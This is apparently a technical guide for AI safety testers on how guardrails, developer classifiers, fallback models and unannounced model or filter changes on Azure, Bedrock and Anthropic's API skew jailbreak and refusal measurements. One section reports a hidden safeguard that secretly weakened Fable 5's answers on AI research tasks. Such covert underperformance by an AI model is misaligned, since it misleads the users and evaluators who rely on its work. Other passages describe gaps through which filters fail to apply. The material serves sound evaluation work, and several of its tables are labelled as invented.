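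A tester cannot bypass an enforced guardrail by naming a looser one in the request. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock combines the organisation's, the account's and the request's guardrails, and the strictest control takes effect. On Azure, however, a guardrail named in a request header replaces the deployment's own. Administrators must set up account-level enforcement separately in each AWS Region, so a script that is filtered in Virginia may run unfiltered in Frankfurt.

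AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes another way for organisations to require a guardrail. An access rule can reject any request that does not name the approved guardrail. Under such a rule, the first request in the example would fail before it reached the model, and the tester should record an access error, not a blocked prompt.

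Whether a guardrail runs can also depend on the endpoint, the web address that a script calls. Bedrock has two, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists guardrails as available on bedrock-runtime but not on bedrock-mantle. AWS recommended bedrock-mantle for new applications in June 2026, then switched its recommendation to bedrock-runtime in August. A laboratory that followed the June advice may have built its tests on an endpoint without guardrails. Testers can check this by adding a nonsense word to the guardrail's word list and sending it at the start of every session. If the word gets through, the guardrail is not running.

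### Azure's and Bedrock's defaults compared

| | OpenAI models on Azure | Models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| General content filter by default | Yes, blocks medium severity and above | None, unless the account or organisation enforces one |
| Prompt-attack detector by default | Yes | No |
| What the harm classifiers rate | Severity | Confidence |
| Strictest setting | Low | High |
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct |
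| Who can run without the harm filters | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any customer whose organisation allows it |

Raw results from the two platforms' default settings are therefore not comparable. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 30 of 100 violent requests on both platforms when no filter intervenes. If Azure's filter stops 20 of those 30, the tester measures an attack success rate of 10% on Azure and 30% on Bedrock, and the model on Bedrock looks three times as easy to jailbreak. AWS now offers OpenAI models too, so a study could make this mistake even with two copies of the same model.

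Bedrock's guardrails use different categories and a different scale from Azure's, so attaching one does not make the results comparable. As with Claude, the tester can instead run the Bedrock model without a guardrail and pass the prompts and answers through Azure AI Content Safety at Azure's default thresholds.

For Claude the gap between the defaults is probably much smaller, since Claude in Foundry appears to have no Microsoft filter either.

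### Checking text without running a model

Amazon also lets customers use its filters without running a model. A call named ApplyGuardrail checks a piece of text, which the tester labels as input or output, against a guardrail. The text can come from any source, including a model on the tester's own computer.

Bedrock allows a two-stage test. The tester first collects the model's answers with no guardrail attached and measures how often it gives harmful help. The tester then runs the saved prompts and answers through ApplyGuardrail, once for each configuration of interest. This produces a model-level attack success rate and a system-level rate for each configuration. Because all the rates come from the same answers, random variation between runs cannot explain the differences. The model-level rate reflects the model alone only if no developer classifier intervened.

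In June 2026 Amazon added a similar call, InvokeGuardrailChecks, which does not require a guardrail. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes it as detect-only, meaning that it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check but never blocks anything. The customer sets the threshold. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a tool for agents, since an application can call it at any step, including to check the tool results that an attached guardrail does not read.

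### How accurate the filters are

Amazon's published figures are of little use to a tester. In 2024 the company claimed that its guardrails could block up to 85% of harmful content, as the journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported. By April 2026 the claim was up to 88% of harmful multimodal content (text and images), according to daily.dev's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross account safeguards*, a summary of Amazon's announcement. Both figures are Amazon's own best-case claims, and neither comes with a sample size, a filter strength or a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a filter that blocked every text would score 100% on the same measure. The figures also don't show that the filters improved by three points in two years, because the later one covers images.

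The Giskard and Enkrypt results for Azure's filters cannot fill the gap, since Amazon uses different classifiers and categories. As on Azure, a laboratory can measure its own configuration with texts it already knows to be harmful or harmless. It sends them to ApplyGuardrail with every filter at High strength and set to detect without blocking, and the reported confidence levels show what all three strengths would have done. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts, the results might look like this invented set:

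| Highest confidence reported | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 2 |
| Medium | 40 | 6 |
| Low | 16 | 22 |
| None | 24 | 170 |

At Low strength the guardrail would block only the top row, so it would miss 80 of the 200 harmful texts (40%) and wrongly block 2 harmless ones (1%). At Medium it would miss 20% of the harmful texts and wrongly block 4% of the harmless ones. At High it would miss 12% and wrongly block 15%. With a sample of 200 harmful texts, the true miss rate at High could plausibly be from about 8% to 17%.

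The choice of harmless texts matters as much as their number. Requests for cake recipes will produce hardly any false alarms, while questions from nurses about overdoses or from novelists about murder will produce more, and these are the harmless requests most likely to trigger a filter in practice. The tester should also record the date of the run with the results, because AWS updates the models behind the filters automatically.

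## The developer's own classifiers and substitute models

Anthropic's own classifiers can block a request to Claude on Bedrock even when the customer has attached no guardrail. Anthropic includes these classifiers with its newer models on every cloud that sells them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as always on, so an ordinary customer cannot leave them out as they can a Bedrock guardrail.

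Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised one of them. Its staff rewrote a "constitution", a set of rules that separates blocked from allowed content. They then prepared training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

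Anthropic sells the same model both with and without these classifiers. Anyone can buy the version with them, Claude Fable 5, but only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos lacks the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of both, Fable scores about as well as Mythos on subjects where the classifiers don't trigger. Where they do, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Fable scores about as well as that model. A laboratory with access to both Fable and Mythos could come close to measuring a model-level and a system-level rate on the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions.

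AWS's *Claude Fable 5* confirms that the classifiers also operate on Bedrock. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock itself, so it presumably runs a copy of the classifiers too.

### The refusal categories

When a classifier stops a request, the response usually names a policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five.

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Harmless work it can also stop |
|---|---|---|
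| cyber | Help with cyberattacks, such as malware or exploits | Defensive security work |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Life-sciences research |
| frontier_llm | Help with building AI models that compete with Anthropic's | Ordinary machine-learning work |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer | Prompts that include a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field |
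| general_harms | Other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy | Other harmless requests |

The reasoning_extraction category can ruin a safety evaluation that contains nothing harmful. Researchers often tell a model to think in a scratchpad before it answers so that they can read its reasoning. This instruction may be in the system prompt or a tool description, and researchers who reuse an old test script may forget it is there. It could cause every prompt in the study to trigger the classifier, regardless of subject. Anthropic advises removing the instruction and reading the summary of the model's thinking that the interface can return.

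The frontier_llm category matters for studies of whether a model can do AI research, because their tasks may look like work on a competing model.

If a refusal fits no named category, its category is null, which Anthropic calls normal and permanent. A refusal may also include a one-sentence explanation, but the wording changes, so scripts should read the category instead. AWS mentions only cybersecurity and biology classifiers on its Fable 5 page. However, Anthropic's billing rules for refusals cover the other categories and apply on every platform, which suggests that all five operate on Bedrock and Foundry too.

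### What a test script receives

Anthropic's classifiers don't return an error when they stop a prompt, as Azure's filter does, but HTTP status 200, the code for success, with the field stop_reason set to "refusal". A script that looks only for errors will therefore miss these refusals. AWS tells customers to treat them as a "primary response path" and warns that refusal rates for Fable 5 are materially higher than for earlier Claude models.

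If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the answer is an empty list, which scripts can mishandle. One of AWS's Python samples for Fable 5 prints the text of the first item without checking the stop reason. That line crashes when the list is empty, and a tester may discard the run as a technical fault. Another script might turn the empty list into blank text and pass it to a keyword judge, which would find no apology and count the attack as successful.

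Large studies often send prompts in batches, where the mistake is even easier to make. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded" because the request itself went through.

A classifier can also stop an answer midway, after the tester has received some of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer. That is sensible for a shopping assistant, but a safety tester should keep it, because it shows that the model had begun to answer and how much text reached the user. In a streamed response, the stop reason arrives near the end, so the script has to read the whole stream before classifying the response.

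Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, so ten tries of one blocked prompt are closer to one observation than to ten. Within a conversation, later turns will also fail unless the tester removes or rewords the turn that triggered the classifier, so a refusal at turn five may be due entirely to an earlier turn.

### Whether the model's own refusals use the same signal

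"Refusal" is an unfortunate name for Anthropic's stop reason, because a classifier may have stopped a request that the model would have answered. A tester therefore needs to know whether the same stop reason also appears when the model itself declines.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about what the stop reason "refusal" covers. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers produce this stop reason, failed input and copyright checks produce a 400 error, and the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. However, a summary table in *Stop reasons and fallback* explains the value only as "Claude declined to respond", and a guide to Anthropic's software for building agents calls it the simplest way to detect when the model declines. Either description could cover the model's own refusals as well as those produced by classifiers.

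The three-way division is the better guide because it is the only one of these descriptions that compares the cases directly. *Refusals and fallback* also defines the category as the policy area that triggered the classifier. Strands Agents, a separate kit for building agents, interprets refusals the same way. It uses one code for a refusal, meaning that a classifier intervened, and a different code for a guardrail. The division may not last, because Anthropic says it is still consolidating its handling of refusals around this stop reason.

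| What happened | HTTP status | Stop reason | Text the tester receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier stopped the request before any output | 200 | refusal | None |
| A classifier stopped the answer midway | 200 | refusal | A fragment |
| The model refused | 200 | Normally end_turn | The refusal, in words |
| The request failed an input or copyright check | 400 | None | An error message |

A tester has to record both the stop reason and the text to tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Suppose that of 200 harmful prompts, classifiers stop 90, the model declines 70 in words and the model helps with 40. Searching the text for apologies would give a refusal rate of 35%, and counting stop reasons would give 45%. Neither figure measures the model's own tendency to refuse. The model declined 70 of the 110 prompts that reached it, but the classifiers had already removed the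 prompts they scored as most dangerous, and the model might have declined a larger or smaller share of those.

### Fallback, step by step

When a classifier blocks a customer's harmless request, a different Claude model can often still answer it. Anthropic calls this fallback. For example, a tester might switch on the default form of fallback and ask Fable 5, through Anthropic's own API, to explain a known software flaw. If a classifier blocks the request, another Claude model may answer it.

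1. A classifier stops the request and gives it the category cyber.
2. The API selects the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and sends it the same request. Anthropic does not publish these recommendations model by model. If a category has none, as with reasoning_extraction, the refusal stands.
3. The fallback model, in this case Opus 4.8, writes an answer.
4. The tester receives one response, with the stop reason of any normal answer.

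The main model field in the response lists Opus 4.8 as the author. A fallback block gives the model that was stopped, the model that took over and the category, and usage.iterations lists every attempt. A tester who saves only the text and the stop reason will attribute the answer to Fable 5.

The customer can instead name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. If classifiers stop all of them, the customer gets the last refusal. Only a classifier can trigger a fallback, so if Fable 5 itself writes a refusal, the customer receives that refusal.

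The outcome can also depend on how quickly the test sends requests. When the fallback model has reached its rate limit (the number of requests it will accept in a given time), the API returns the original refusal. A laboratory that sends a thousand prompts in ten minutes may get refusals to prompts that Opus would have answered in a slower run.

If a classifier acts midway through an answer, the result depends on whether the response is streamed. In a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so the tester receives a single answer written by two models. The event that opens the stream still names Fable 5. In an ordinary response, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. Two laboratories could therefore send the same prompt and judge quite different answers if only one of them used streaming.

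Later turns of a conversation are harder to attribute to a model because of what Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered. If the next request in that conversation also has fallback switched on, the API sends it to the substitute without trying the first model.

For example, a tester might run a five-turn conversation that begins with general chemistry and becomes more dangerous. A classifier stops turn two, and Opus 4.8 answers it. Turns three to five can then go straight to Opus 4.8, even if turn three is harmless. The responses to those turns contain no fallback block, because no classifier stopped them, and only the model field and the list of attempts show that a substitute answered. If the tester gets dangerous help at turn five and has checked only for fallback blocks, the paper will report a jailbreak of Fable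 5, although Opus 4.8 had been answering since turn two.

The API stores the routing decision as a hash, a short code computed from the opening of the conversation, and applies it across the customer's organisation. If anyone there reruns the same script within the hour, the substitute may therefore answer from an early turn. Anthropic also describes the routing as best-effort, so the first model can return at any point. The simplest protection is to leave fallback off in a study of one model.

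The fallback setting does not carry over to model calls that an agent's tools make. The main agent might continue on Opus while one of its helpers, which has no fallback, stops with a refusal.

### The same request on different routes

As of November 2026, Anthropic offered this automatic, server-side fallback on its own API and on a version of Claude that it manages on Google Cloud. In June it had listed its own API and Claude Platform on AWS. Neither list includes Bedrock or Foundry, though Anthropic does not explicitly rule them out. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* also suggests that the fallback is unavailable on Bedrock, since it describes only retries that the customer makes, on Opus 5 or Opus 4.8.

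| Route to Fable 5 | What happens when a classifier stops the request |
|---|---|
| Claude's apps and website | An Opus model answers, and the user sees a notice |
| Anthropic's API, default settings | Refusal, with a category |
| Anthropic's API, fallback switched on | A substitute answers if one is available |
| Bedrock or Foundry | Refusal, unless the customer's own software retries |

A tester who asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in code could thus receive a full report through Anthropic's API and an empty response through Bedrock, even though the weights and the classifier's decision were the same. Whether the report counts as a success depends on the scoring, but the difference is not evidence that Bedrock is safer.

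Laboratories can easily overlook a risk in the last row of the table. Anthropic's software development kit includes an optional component that, on any platform, retries refused requests with another model and keeps the conversation on the model that accepted. A laboratory that borrowed its code from a commercial project may be running this component on Bedrock without having chosen to.

News reports tend to describe how the models behave in the apps. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), for example, states that an earlier Opus model answers any request that Fable 5.2 blocks. A tester who expected the same substitution from the API would misread the refusals.

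### The hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers

The developer chooses whether to send any of these signals. For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic ran a safeguard on Fable 5 that sent none.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June. It said in the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. The limits would not be visible to users, and requests would not be passed to another model. thezvi quoted the methods in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could change the prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) or use a small amount of extra training to alter the model's behaviour. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

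Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that critics feared it would hinder academic research. According to Fortune (2026), the basic complaint was that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't.

By 11 June Anthropic had reversed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and released sooner, with few false alarms. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Such requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 in the apps and return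 a refusal with a reason on the API. Anthropic revised the system card the same day and noted the change in its list of corrections.

The company's argument has some force for an ordinary customer, who might prefer a slightly worse answer to a blocked one. It fails for a tester, because a weakened answer does not look like a block. The response has status 200, the usual stop reason and the requested model's name, and reads like a fluent attempt at the task.

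Suppose a laboratory gave Fable 5 fifty problems in training large models on 10 June, and it solved 20 but would have solved 35 without the safeguard. The laboratory would underestimate the model's ability at AI research. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because the safeguard would lower the score every time and the results would agree. In a jailbreak study, the judge would mark a poor answer as a failed attack, so the model would look more resistant to jailbreaks than it would be without the safeguard.

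The 0.03% figure is no reassurance to such a laboratory, because it is an average over all customers. Every prompt in a study of AI research could have been in the affected group.

The damage to published work is probably small. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June, when US export controls took effect, and restored it from 1 July, after the change of policy. Results from 9 to 12 June on AI development tasks are suspect, and readers can't tell whether a paper's results fall in that period if it gives no test dates. The more lasting problem is that outsiders relied on Anthropic to disclose the safeguard. If a developer added a similar safeguard without disclosing it, a tester with only a hosted API might notice an odd weakness in one subject but could not tell whether the cause was a safeguard or a lack of skill.

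### The safety margin

Anthropic's visible classifiers also distort measurements, because the company deliberately sets them to block some requests it believes are harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and only requests that look clearly safe get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the margin for this model was much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, the margin was so large that Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked.

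The trade is between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 requests about computer security include 100 harmful ones. These invented figures show what a wider margin might do:

| Margin | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stopped requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 of 100 | 100 of 9,900 | 47% |
| Wide | 99 of 100 | 2,000 of 9,900 | 5% |

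With the wide margin, the cyber classifier misses one attack instead of ten, but 19 out of 20 requests it blocks are harmless. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt was dangerous. Testers should label prompts as harmful or harmless before sending them, and never base the label on whether the classifier blocked the prompt.

Classifiers can badly distort studies of over-refusal, which measure how often a model turns away harmless requests. According to the system card, the model itself very rarely declined harmless prompts in the general policy areas Anthropic tested. Yet if a laboratory had sent it school-level biology questions in June, a classifier would have stopped most of them. The two findings are compatible because the system card's result reflects the model's training rather than the classifier.

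The margin has moved several times. On 30 June Anthropic announced a new cyber classifier in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, and acknowledged that it would flag more routine coding and debugging. On 7 August the company said that a retrained biology classifier had cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms mostly got through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5. Mediasat reports that, by Anthropic's account, blocks fell by about a further 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

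These percentages show how many requests the classifiers block, but not how many harmful requests the looser settings let through. A fall in blocks could therefore mean that a classifier is more accurate or just more permissive. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but an outside group would need its own labelled prompts to check this.

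### What OpenAI documents

OpenAI has its own safeguards, but much less is documented about how they work on other companies' clouds. On its own API, OpenAI says it may hold back a streamed answer for more checks if its monitoring suggests that a user may be breaking the rules. The text starts to arrive once the checks pass, but if they fail, the request stops and the user sees no text. OpenAI says it may also block an individual user's access to a model.

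The user's behaviour partly triggers these checks, whereas Anthropic describes its classifiers in terms of the request and the answer. A tester who has already sent 300 harmful prompts may face checks that a new customer would not, so the order of the prompts could affect the results. Customers can attach an identifier for each of their end users, so a study that uses one identifier throughout might be treated differently from one that uses many. Recording the delay before the first word of each answer would give some sign of whether the extra checks had run.

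None of this necessarily applies on Azure, where the models run without contacting OpenAI's services. In a default deployment, the live checks are Microsoft's content filters, and OpenAI's contribution is the model's training.

The arrangement on Bedrock is less clear. According to AWS's *OpenAI models*, AWS sells open-weight OpenAI models and closed ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. For the closed models, AWS keeps for up to 30 days the traffic that classifiers have flagged, for automated abuse detection after the event. AWS does not say there whose classifiers these are or whether they can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

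| | Claude | OpenAI's closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Classifiers stop requests and name a category | Extra checks may delay or stop an answer |
| Azure | Anthropic's classifiers | Microsoft's filters, with no link to OpenAI's services |
| Bedrock | Anthropic's classifiers, with the refusal signal | Classifiers flag traffic for later review; live blocking unclear |

A laboratory can narrow down why some prompts produce no text by sending the same prompts to one OpenAI model on OpenAI's API, on Azure, and on Bedrock without a guardrail. If some prompts produce no text on OpenAI's API but an answer or a written refusal on Bedrock, the likely cause is a check on OpenAI's side. If they produce no text on Bedrock either, the tester should save the full response and record the cause as unknown, because OpenAI's models on Bedrock have no clearly documented equivalent of Anthropic's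 refusal signal.

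## Changes in the model or filter behind a fixed name

A laboratory can send the same prompts to the same model name six months apart and get a different attack success rate, even if no one has announced a change. The name identifies a product, and the weights, the software that runs them, any hidden text in the prompt and the filters can all change while the name stays the same.

### What a model name leaves open

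Developers often sell several releases under one family name and tell them apart by date. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 are different releases, so a paper that reports only "gpt-3.5-turbo" doesn't identify which release was tested. Testers should use the dated name where one exists. On Azure they should also check whether automatic upgrades are on, because an upgrade during a study would mix two models in one result.

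The name in a test script can be even less informative, because Foundry customers can name their own deployments and their scripts send that name to Azure. Anthropic gives "my-claude-deployment" as an example. Anyone who reuses a colleague's script has to check the portal to learn which model it calls. For Claude, the portal's "Model version" field shows who hosts the model, so reporting it in a paper won't identify the release either. The field is more useful for other models. Microsoft's catalogue page for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, lists "Version: 4" under the original name. A paper that includes this number at least lets readers distinguish runs on different versions.

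Requests to the same deployment may also run in different places. A Data Zone deployment of Claude keeps the computation in the United States, while a Global one has no such limit. The location shouldn't matter if every machine is set up the same way, but sometimes one isn't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A safety study run in those weeks could have collected some answers from faulty machines.

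Providers can also save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer digits), which slightly changes the probability of each next word. They also choose the serving software and the maximum length of prompts and answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared sellers of open-weight models and found that the same model can come with different context windows, the limit on how much text it can handle at once. A jailbreak that relies on a very long prompt might therefore fit on one service but be too long for another.

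In August 2025, outdated serving software on Azure changed how gpt-oss-120b ran. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave the model a mathematics test through several providers that month, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model scored 93.3% through six providers, 83.3% through Amazon and 80.0% through Azure. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a common serving program, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft fixed the problem within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. A safety test of "gpt-oss-120b on Azure, high effort" from the week before the fix would have measured the model at medium effort, with no sign of this in the model name.

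Before a model reads a conversation, the serving software wraps it in a template, which may add hidden text that is harder to notice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. They compared their own count of prompt tokens with the counts the hosted services reported, and concluded that the services were using the older Llama 3 template, which has no date. By October 2024 one of them, Together AI, had switched to the template with the date. Testers can make the same check wherever the service reports token counts and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is public. An unexplained rise in the count for a fixed prompt suggests that someone has added text.

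### The default for jailbreak detection on Azure

Microsoft can change its filters without changing the model. Its documentation from the winter of 2024–25 appears to record such a change to the default setting of the detector for user prompt attacks, which Microsoft then called jailbreak risk detection.

A November 2024 copy of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described the detector as "optional and off by default". In February 2025, the corresponding guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, described it as on by default. The default for the harm filters was the same in both.

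Suppose a laboratory sends 200 jailbreak prompts to an OpenAI model with the detector off, and the harm filters let 50 usable answers through, an attack success rate of 25%. The laboratory then repeats the test with the detector on, and the detector stops 35 of the 50 prompts that had worked. The rate falls to 7.5%, although the model, the prompts and the harm filters are the same. Readers who saw only the model name and the two rates would probably think OpenAI had made the model safer.

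The date of the change is uncertain because the November guide contradicts itself. Its introduction describes the detector as off by default, but a table further down lists the default as "On". Microsoft may have changed the default before November and updated only the table, or the table may have been wrong. In a paper from late 2024, "default filters" could therefore mean either setting. The full responses, if saved, could show which one applied, because Azure's annotations record whether the detector ran.

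The table's entry for indirect attacks changed in the opposite direction, from on in November to off in February. If both entries were right, a study of instructions hidden in documents would have run against a weaker default in February than in November, while a study of ordinary jailbreaks would have run against the same default or a stronger one. In November, customers also could not configure the filters for o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, but by February they could configure the filters for every Azure OpenAI model.

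AWS can update the classifiers behind a Bedrock guardrail without changing its version number, so the filter can change even when its configuration is fixed. Testers can detect such a change by running the same known harmful and harmless texts through ApplyGuardrail each day of testing.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the expected model

Gao and colleagues test whether a model has changed by comparing two collections of answers, one from a reference copy of the model and one from the hosted endpoint. A single pair of answers isn't enough, because a model's word choice is partly random and two answers can differ even when the model is the same.

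1. The tester takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asks for a continuation of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.
2. The tester collects an average of ten answers per passage from the reference weights, and the same number from the endpoint.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same passage and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the endpoint's sample, and pairs with one answer from each. It combines the averages into a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy.
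5. The program draws both samples from the reference model 1,000 times, to learn how large the distance gets by chance.
6. If fewer than 1% of those chance distances are as large as the one observed, the test rejects the idea that the endpoint serves the reference model.

With S for average similarity, the distance is:

D = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 · S(reference, endpoint)

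If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal, so D should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 36%, and a mixed pair at 29%. Then D = 0.30 + 0.36 − 0.58 = 0.08. Whether 0.08 is large depends on the chance distances from the fifth step.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, covering the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. To be lenient with providers, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights and at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. They also tested the two smaller models on coding tasks (HumanEval) and general instructions (UltraChat). Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed at least one test.

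The study covered both Amazon Bedrock and Azure AI Studio, a predecessor of Foundry. Azure's four endpoints passed every test. Three of Bedrock's four failed at least one:

| Model on Bedrock | Wikipedia | HumanEval | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3 70B | Pass | No result given | No result given |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Fail | No result given | No result given |

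The study doesn't identify what Amazon did differently. Quantization, a different template or a fault in the sampling settings could each have caused the failures. The passes also don't prove that Azure ran Meta's weights unaltered. In simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of changes, but this varied greatly by model. It always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama 3 70B but did so only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate. The simulations compared tokens, while the hosted audits had to compare characters, which makes the test weaker.

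Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints also passed every test. The paper discloses his role, and the code and data are public, so others can check the result. An audit cost less than a dollar, so researchers can afford to run one at the start and end of any study.

For a jailbreak study, the choice of prompts matters more than the cost. Wikipedia passages rarely trigger a safety filter, so an endpoint tested with them can pass even if its provider has just installed a much stricter filter. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and included two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The paper warns that a pass doesn't certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

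Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can still use the test to compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, or to compare answers from two sellers of the same model. A laboratory could collect 250 answers from GPT-4o on Azure on the first day of a study and another 250 on the last. A rejection would show that something had changed between the two dates.

### What text alone can reveal

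Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their quantized versions. Accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about chance, although similar classifiers had reached about 98% when distinguishing different models. Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. Models often gave their family name, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantization were reliable, and a one-line system prompt could make a model claim to be another company's.

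The equality test is less sensitive when a provider sends only some requests to another model. Its distance is a squared quantity, so if a share s of requests is switched, the expected distance is s² times what it would be under full substitution. If one request in five is switched, the expected distance is only 4% as large. The tester can make up for this with more samples, but the number needed rises quickly as s falls. Azure and Amazon have far more to lose from secret substitution than an unofficial reseller, so for their customers a partial change is more likely to come from a gradual upgrade or a few faulty machines, which are just as hard to detect.

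*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that aims to be harder to evade, and extends the problem to jailbroken or maliciously fine-tuned models. This matters for safety work because a little extra training could change how often a model refuses while leaving most of its other answers much the same.

Changes are much easier to detect when a service returns log probabilities, the model's scores for its most likely next tokens, as some do on request. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the scores for the first token of each reply. Because the scores vary slightly between requests, the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24 and flagged only large jumps. In laboratory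 trials, the method could detect one additional training step. Hourly tracking would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the equality test.

The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The four Azure endpoints had two, including one on GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none. This is some evidence that the same model name can have a different history of changes on Azure than at OpenAI, but two changes are too few to compare how often the companies make changes. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

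Neither Bedrock nor Anthropic returned log probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. Azure returned the top five for endpoints that supported them. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any log probabilities.

In 2026 several of the same researchers published a method that needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, most prompts always give the same first token, but a border input can give either of the two. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so only one of them still appears. To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services this takes fewer than 1,500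 requests. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost one-thirtieth as much as other text-only tests. The tester must be able to control the temperature, and the method detects changes without identifying them.

### Running the same weights locally and in the cloud

With an open-weight model, a tester can go further and measure how much of a result comes from the cloud. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suits this well because Azure sells it, Amazon offers it on Bedrock, and anyone can download it. The tester runs the same harmful prompts in three set-ups. These invented results are for 1,000 prompts:

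| Set-up | Usable harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the tester's own machine | 240 | 24% |
| Same model on Bedrock, no guardrail | 200 | 20% |
| Same model on Bedrock, with a guardrail | 60 | 6% |

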